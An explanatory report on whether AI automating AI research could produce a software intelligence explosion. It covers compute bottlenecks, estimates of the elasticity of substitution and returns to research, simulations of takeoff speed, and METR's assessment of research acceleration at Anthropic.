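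### A formula for combining labour and experiments

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. For research labour L and experiment compute E, a common form is:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research, and L, E and R all equal 1 today. The weight a measures how much labour matters at this starting point. If a is 0.5, one percent more labour and one percent more compute each speed up research by half a percent. The number ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ:

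σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If σ is close to 0, extra labour is almost useless without extra experiments, just as extra drivers are little use without extra trucks. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = L^a × E^(1−a), known as the Cobb–Douglas function.

The table shows how many times faster research becomes when labour grows, experiment compute stays fixed and a is 0.5.

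| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. R then approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × E, which more labour cannot raise. Doubling the number of experiments would double the ceiling.

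All the values of σ give fairly similar results with ten times the labour, but the results differ by a factor of more than 100,000 with a million times the labour. A small speed-up in research as AI takes over some of the work is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a takeoff.

### The case for a low ceiling

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion point to other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ between labour and capital, such as machines and buildings, at 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Tom Davidson examines their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100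 times today's pace.

Models of AI research still borrow such values. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a σ of 0.61 from a model of AI's effect on economic growth, with a range from 0 to 0.83. But σ there describes how easily one research task replaces another, and the model leaves out experiment compute.

### How much compute goes into experiments?

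Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about 10% of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to trial runs, basic research, generating synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released.

These figures are rough. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

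Two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026 show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of this spending that went to final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. Both Chinese companies could learn from what the leaders had already tried, yet they still spent most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final runs. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

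A large budget for experiments shows that a company values them, but it doesn't show that more labour couldn't replace them. A company would also spend heavily on compute if compute were a cheap substitute for scarce researchers.

The figures do show how little compute a company could move into experiments during a takeoff. If OpenAI had cancelled all its final training runs in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more compute for other research. If it had also stopped serving customers, on which it spent $1.8 billion, the increase would have been about 50%. AI systems doing research would need some of the same chips to run on.

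### An estimate from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ for AI research itself. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher, and σ determines how much more:

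ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 2, the company uses 100 times as much compute per researcher, so its compute bill grows tenfold relative to its wage bill. If σ is 0.5, it uses only about 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, so its compute bill falls by about two-thirds relative to its wage bill.

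As compute became much cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research spending. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

They then replaced total research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at about the size of its largest models, because a test on a small model may not show what works in a large one. Each operation had become cheaper, but the models had grown so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. For example, if the price of an operation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much. Companies were spending a growing share of their money on these experiments even as the price rose, which suggests that they had no good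 replacement for them. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which labour without more experiments adds nothing.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with other data and methods.

| Data or method | σ with total research compute | σ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
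| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to reduce bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe all the results as similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so it implies a ceiling. If *a* = 0.5, that ceiling would be about 325 times today's pace.

The data on total compute are better, but adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation changed σ a great deal, which should not have happened if total compute were the right measure.

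The weakest data are on research compute, the quantity in dispute. Whitfill and Wu had only a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the estimate based on those experiments badly wrong. Training compute appears on both sides of the equation, so σ reflects only how the number of employees moved with prices, not how companies changed their experiments.

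The ratio is also uncertain. If research means everything except final training runs, Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research compute as on training, rather than a third as much. The headcounts include employees who did no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings "inconclusive" in September 2026. They also doubt that anyone knows the right form of the function, because it depends on how much greater intelligence helps research and on how AI researchers differ from human ones.

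### Could better research methods raise the ceiling?

Davidson thinks labour can replace compute in AI research more easily than it can replace machines in a factory. One reason is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can test twice as many ideas on such models with the same chips.

Sceptics answer that improving the best models requires tests on models nearly as large. If a company trains its best model with all the compute it can spare, the same amount of compute is enough for only a hundred tests that each use 1% as much, however efficient its algorithms are. Davidson replies that for ten years the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier tests has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

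That history is weaker evidence than it seems. Any one company could have kept up its own testing as its models grew, for instance by always running 500 tests, each a thousandth the size of its final training run. Part of the measured progress also came from methods whose benefits grew simply because training runs got larger.

Davidson also expects AI researchers to learn more from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full training run, a company could run a thousand times as many experiments, which would raise the ceiling in the formula a thousandfold. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain like this leaves σ unchanged. To keep raising the ceiling, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones.

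Researchers could also design methods for smaller training runs, which would let them run many tests at close to full size. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that they might target runs of about 10^25 operations, even if their company could carry out a run a thousand times larger. He estimates that the company would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it might soon recover if research went much faster.

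A critic asked whether anyone could have invented reasoning models, or models that use software tools, by experimenting with models the size of GPT-2. Such weak models would probably have shown no benefit from either method. This is a good argument against very small tests but a weaker one against Greenblatt's proposal, because 10^25 operations is thousands of times more than it took to train GPT-2.

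Better judgement about which experiments to run could save compute too. AI researchers could think longer about each design, stop unpromising runs early and find programming errors before they waste chip time. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI systems each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a language model, and those that used more compute did not produce better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 GPU-hours, but people rated its model above those of two competitors that had each used about 1,000.

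Sceptics can point to *MLS-Bench* (May 2026), which tested five AI agents on improving the training of a model with 345 million weights. In the standard test, each agent could make three full training runs. In another version, it could divide the compute for two of those runs among experiments of any size. This gave the agents more options, but their results were generally worse. Newer models may choose experiments better. Still, researchers learn which experiments are worth running largely by seeing the results of earlier ones, and thinking faster doesn't provide those results any sooner.

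Davidson also doubts that economists' values of σ apply to a takeoff. The studies behind them typically compare ratios of labour to capital that differ by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster thinkers. In a survey Davidson mentions, eight AI researchers compared two imaginary companies, one where every researcher is as good as the median employee and one where every researcher is as good as the top employee. Their median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast in the second.

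Over longer periods, the economy behaves more as if σ were 1. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because people invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks rather than decades.

Sceptics reply that a poor estimate can be wrong in either direction. Doubts about factory data don't show that σ is high in AI research, and eight people's guesses about colleagues they have never had are weak evidence. AI companies have also spent many years adapting their methods to growing compute, and new methods that rely on far more thinking per experiment might themselves need testing.

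Finally, Davidson argues that one successful route would be enough. If new model designs require too many large experiments, AI researchers could write better software around existing models or use those models to produce better training data. Some of these routes need little compute for experiments, but a route that avoids experiments may soon run out of improvements.

Overall, Davidson expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1 and a ceiling of at least 32 times today's pace. He considers a ceiling below 10 times implausible, given how much AI researchers could do to improve experiments, but accepts that a sceptic could disagree. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

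### Which input is scarce today?

The ceilings in these arguments are for a = 0.5, which means that labour and experiments matter equally today. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling would be 10 times today's pace if a were 0.9, but only 1.1 times if a were 0.1.

Greenblatt objects that the sceptics take the present balance between researchers and chips for granted. In a world with our chips but only one slow AI researcher, an economist could set a to 0.5 and σ to 0.71 and conclude that unlimited labour would make research at most 5.7 times as fast. The economist would clearly be wrong, because our own companies, with their thousands of researchers, make progress far more than 5.7 times as fast as that one researcher would.

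The mistake is to keep a the same when the amount of labour changes. Suppose a is 0.5 and σ is 0.71 in our world. With a hundredth of our labour, research would be about 26 times slower, and the ceiling would be about 144 times that slower pace. An economist in that world would need an a of about 0.86, not 0.5, to get the right ceiling, because labour is the scarce input there.

Davidson replied that neither research labour nor compute seems very scarce at present. Companies pay the best researchers very high salaries, and researchers keep asking for more compute. This is reasonable evidence that both are valuable, but it doesn't establish that they matter equally or what σ is.

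Greenblatt also argues from history that compute and labour are not strong complements. The compute available for AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2025, far more than the number of researchers did. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become so scarce relative to compute that more compute would hardly help, but companies still want more compute. Sceptics answer that the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown in the same way.

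### A slow company and a fast one

Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) compares three imaginary companies. All have the same total compute, but their researchers differ in number, ability and the time they have to work.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
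| Their ability | All like the median at today's leading companies | Similar to today's mix | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with ten million H100s whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they fit 50 years of work into one year. SlowCorp is roughly as far behind NormalCorp as NormalCorp is behind AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If that is right, he argues that AutomatedCorp should be at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why extra labour helps a great deal up to today's level but very little beyond it.

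One possible explanation is that companies have already balanced their spending between researchers and chips. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the harvest, but a hundred times the usual water wouldn't grow a hundred times as much wheat. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because companies have already greatly changed their use of compute and can't simply pay for researchers who think faster.

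A reader raised a different objection, that the comparison exaggerates how much SlowCorp loses from having less labour, and therefore how much AutomatedCorp should expect to gain. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee and only a week to use them, which is too short for a normal pretraining run. It would do badly partly because today's methods suit companies with far more labour per chip. If AI research had always faced such conditions, people would have developed shorter, more parallel training runs and automated more of the testing.

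Even if the guess about AutomatedCorp is correct, σ remains uncertain because it depends on how one counts labour. Fifty times as many researchers working 50 times as fast supply 2,500 times as much labour, ignoring their greater ability. If that makes research 20 times as fast and a is 0.5, σ is about 0.9, so there is a ceiling. But Greenblatt assumes that many of the extra researchers would get in each other's way, so having 50 times as many would only about triple the effective number. Labour then grows about 160-fold and σ is about 1.2, so there is no ceiling.

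Losses from working in parallel are a separate limit on progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. Twice as many factories with twice as many workers can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Doubling both chips and researchers might therefore less than double the pace of progress, whatever the value of σ.

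### How could researchers measure σ?

Comparing projects that happened to use different amounts of compute can mislead. In *RSI Arena*, the AI systems that used more compute did no better than the others, but they also differed in skill. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same agent with the same model. Runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. But an agent may keep running because its search is already going well, so the correlation doesn't prove that more compute caused the better scores.

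Whitfill and Wu plan to avoid this problem with randomised trials. To estimate σ, a trial would have to vary both labour and compute and see whether extra labour helps more when compute is plentiful. With a at 0.5, the formula predicts these gains from ten times the labour:

| σ | Gain with today's compute | Gain with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 5.5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
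| 2 | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |

If labour and compute are complements, more compute makes extra labour more valuable. If they are substitutes, it makes extra labour less valuable.

Such trials are much cheaper to run with AI agents than with teams of people. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, experimenters can change an agent's budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them while keeping everything else the same. They could vary labour separately by changing the number of agents or how long each one may think.

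*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. The researcher, human or AI, decides what to test, and a separate coding agent runs the experiments on one H100, with a limit of 40 GPU-hours. Repeating the test with larger and smaller limits could show how much compute good judgement saves.

But forty GPU-hours is a tiny fraction of what a leading company uses, so a high σ in this test might not hold for experiments on the largest models. Only the few organisations with enough chips could run the trial at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much experiment compute they use in each area of research and how this changes over time. Those figures would at least replace the fixed ratio of one third with real data.

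## Would AI research on a fixed stock of chips accelerate or die away?

Suppose AI systems take over all of a company's research and the company gets no more chips. Each improvement in algorithms lets the same chips do more research, but further improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates if the first effect is stronger and dies away if the second is. Several recent estimates put the two effects close to balance, so they can't settle which would happen. Even if progress were slowing, it could stay fast for a year or so because it would start fast.

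### The feedback condition

If better algorithms halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many on the same chips and do twice as much research each month. The next doubling of efficiency will probably take more research than the last, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Progress accelerates if that doubling takes less than twice as much research, since the larger workforce finishes it sooner than the last one, and slows if it takes more than twice as much.

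Economists describe this with the return to research, r, which is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more cumulative research effort. In terms of doublings, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers are available to do it:

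time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an example in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one researcher. Its first two papers double efficiency, so the chips can run two researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four.

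| r | Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.7 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

With r at 1.7, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. But algorithms can't become infinitely efficient, so r has to fall to zero as they approach the best possible efficiency, and the formula applies only before then.

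Progress can be rapid for a while even if the return, r, is below 1. Suppose efficiency first doubles in 30 days. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency grows about thirtyfold in ten months. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the same gain takes less than eleven weeks.

### What is the return to research?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. If the number of researchers in a field doubles while efficiency doubles twice, r is roughly 2. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates by Epoch AI:

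| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4. Tadepalli lists a later estimate of 1.9 for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2.

Eth and Davidson first put the return for AI software as a whole at 1–4, because these figures leave out most improvements made after pretraining and many new abilities. They then lowered it to about 0.5–2, because the data come from years when compute was growing. More chips allowed more experiments, and each new scale of training gave researchers a chance to find methods nobody could have tested before.

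A few months later, Davidson and Thomas Houlden went through such adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Methods used after pretraining add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
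| Researchers get no new scales of compute to explore | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first increase assumes that a model trained with twice the effective compute is as useful for research as four times as many copies of the old model. The reduction from 3 to 1.7 comes from two studies of image recognition. One found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. The other found a doubling every 16 months, but it measured progress at a fixed level of ability, which leaves out methods that only work at larger scales.

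These adjustments matter more than the original measurement. Without the doubling for capability, the final figure would be 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden also estimate a return of 1–2 from more efficient running of models alone, and think r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even on that basis. But they don't apply the three reductions at the bottom of the table, which would bring that estimate down to about 0.3–0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much research gains from smarter models, compared with more copies of the same model.

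### How short can a training cycle get?

Eth and Davidson treat training time as a separate obstacle from the shortage of compute for experiments, because a better training method helps only after a model has been trained with it. AI researchers might avoid some of the delay by improving prompts, tools and short training stages that leave most of the model unchanged.

Companies could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rises thirtyfold, a company can cut a two-month run to 20 days on the same chips and still train its next model with ten times the effective compute. Davidson and Houlden modelled this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of research doubles. The requirement hardly changed their results. In a typical accelerating case, software efficiency had to double about six times, instead of five, before the pace of research doubled.

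Their calculation assumes that training can keep getting shorter. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that each cycle of the feedback loop probably has a minimum length. Rewriting the program around a model can take seconds, but it improves only a small part of the system. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

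If the cycle has a minimum length, progress can't become infinite within a finite time, however much each cycle adds, but it can still be very fast. For example, if the shortest possible cycle takes a week and each cycle makes the AI 10% more capable by some measure, growth settles at a constant rate of about 140-fold a year. Delays in moving data between chips probably set one such minimum, because training needs many updates in sequence.

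### Simulating a year of AI research

Davidson and Houlden used their estimates to simulate a company where 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the researcher but thinking 30 times as fast. They assumed the company never pauses for safety checks and its total compute stays fixed. They also set the elasticity of substitution to 1, so a shortage of experiments slows research but does not cap its speed.

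The simulations drew four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Benefit of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The input p reflects duplicated work and limited compute for experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers makes research 2^p times as fast, which is only 23% faster when p is 0.3. The formula becomes:

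time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

At the median values, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. This acceleration is much gentler than in the example with papers, and it weakens as r falls.

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so achieving three years' worth of overall progress with software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. The last column below uses the same range of initial speed-ups and shows the odds if research kept its initial speed throughout.

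| Progress | Within | Odds in the simulations | Odds at a steady speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop barely changes the odds, because some simulated companies speed up and others slow down. It has a much larger effect on the chance of an extreme burst lasting a few months. The estimated chances of about 60% for three years of progress and about 20% for ten depend mainly on the assumed initial speed-up.

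Evidence for that speed-up is thin. Five AI researchers who answered a survey expected overall progress to become 2–20 times as fast, with an average of 5. A standard formula for combining labour and compute gives a 15-fold speed-up in software progress. Both figures might be too high, because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. A version of the simulation that reached full automation gradually gave odds of 59% and 32%, but it also started with a higher return and more room for improvement.

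Three years of progress would mean about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and advise readers to trust at most one significant figure.

### How many AI researchers can work at once?

In these simulations, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by the same percentage whether there are a thousand or a billion of them. Trammell thinks this can't be right, because even if a robot factory hired every engineer in the world, it could not double its productivity in ten minutes. The engineers would still have to plan changes, then make them, then test them.

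Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at the same time. The effective amount of research is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that researchers can divide up and recombine with existing tools and methods. Extra AI researchers help as before below the ceiling, but once research effort reaches it, adding more has no effect until the tools improve.

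One reason for a ceiling in AI research is serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Speeding up that sequence takes better technology, such as faster chips, rather than more chips.

Coordination is another reason. A million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. They have an advantage over people in this, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal when AI takes over research, but only once. But copies also tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

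The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual feedback condition still applies. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, though later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may permanently speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

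A return above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in this model, but not sufficient. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise that size.

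### Is today's feedback loop strong enough?

Full automation is not necessary for a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI that helps human researchers already improves itself fast enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

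return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities of the steps in the loop gives the size of a small improvement after one pass, relative to its original size. If the product is above 1, the improvement has grown.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research both grew about threefold a year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has raised the score by roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by the same amount has the same effect. The product is therefore above 1 if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than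 1/6.5, or about 15%.

One estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, which is too low for the loop to sustain an acceleration.

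The true figure for this period may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Research also depends on compute, so total research effort rises less than researchers' productivity does.

But 9% is an average, and the gain per point is probably rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those 8 would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold.

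The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. With the growth in research inputs held at threefold a year, the estimates discussed earlier in this report give very different answers:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

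With a tenfold yearly gain, a 9% increase per point would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than assumed, which would lower the estimated return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### More AI researchers or a wider range of tasks?

A single measure of research effort treats many weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. To avoid this, Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. An explosion on fixed chips requires a return above 1 for both.

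If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold research back, much as Amdahl's law limits the speed of a program. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more kinds of work, so total research can't exceed what its people and that labour can do together.

Tadepalli estimates the capability return from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli compares the horizon with the lengths of METR's test tasks and finds that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

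The resulting capability return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return is only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations. Only the capability return was above 1 in another 37%, only the efficiency return was in 7%, and neither was in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

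Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, and uncertainty about its growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. The most direct data track how much compute models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Using only those data would raise the estimated efficiency return to about 1.4, but they cover only a few open models over a short period.

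### The case against acceleration

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to argue that the feedback loop would need to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Their own figures imply that it would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger. With their other inputs unchanged, Naam's range would mean that AI had multiplied research effort by 1.3–1.6 over those 16 ECI points, rather than by 4. Whether the loop can sustain itself therefore depends largely on how far engineers' productivity gains translate into research progress.

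Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in AI's abilities bring sharply diminishing returns, and that there is no sign of runaway progress. Maintaining the current pace takes exponentially growing resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

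Estimates of r already account for the need for exponentially growing resources, so that need alone doesn't determine whether research would accelerate or die away. The outcome depends on whether AI can increase its own research effort fast enough to keep up. Chips have also needed rapidly growing research budgets, yet Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the price of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, remains agnostic because the argument rests on many assumptions.

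The lack of acceleration so far is better evidence about today's feedback loop than about a later one. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the return may change beyond that range. When the true return is close to the threshold of 1, small measurement errors can also reverse the prediction.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to AI research but expects friction to make progress look more linear than exponential. A runaway loop requires AI to keep improving itself, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. Lambert doubts all three conditions, since adding agents and compute to a problem also adds repetition and waste.

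He takes up the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence. Allen's evidence included patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. But patents differ greatly in value, and the figure describes human inventors, whose number doesn't grow when they have a good idea. The brake is the same effect that lowers r, so its existence alone doesn't show that research would die away.

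Lambert objects to narrow research because improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts text, doesn't always make the model more useful. AI agents are good at improving such scores, but the best researchers make many methods work together. He says more than 90% of the challenge in the training after pretraining is getting the last 1–3% of performance without damaging other abilities.

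Tadepalli's high capability return is only a partial answer, because it comes from tasks whose results are relatively easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think progress is more likely to accelerate on such tasks than in general. They add that this narrow progress might spread, for instance if an AI trying to improve a benchmark score discovered a way to learn from far less data.

Even if the sceptics are right that research would not keep accelerating, automation could still give it a large one-time speed-up. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times faster and the pace never rises again, so each year brings a decade of progress at the human pace. But part of the progress humans make comes from adding chips. If compute accounts for half of it, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the same speed-up on a fixed stock of chips would yield roughly five years of progress in one.

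## What have AI companies' records shown about the scarce input?

In the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, and outside evaluators attributed most of the increase to AI helping with research. This is the best evidence so far that research labour was a scarce input. But Anthropic could run more experiments as its researchers got faster, and it has not published how many more it ran. So its record can't directly show what AI would achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

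### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

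The evaluators measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
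| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

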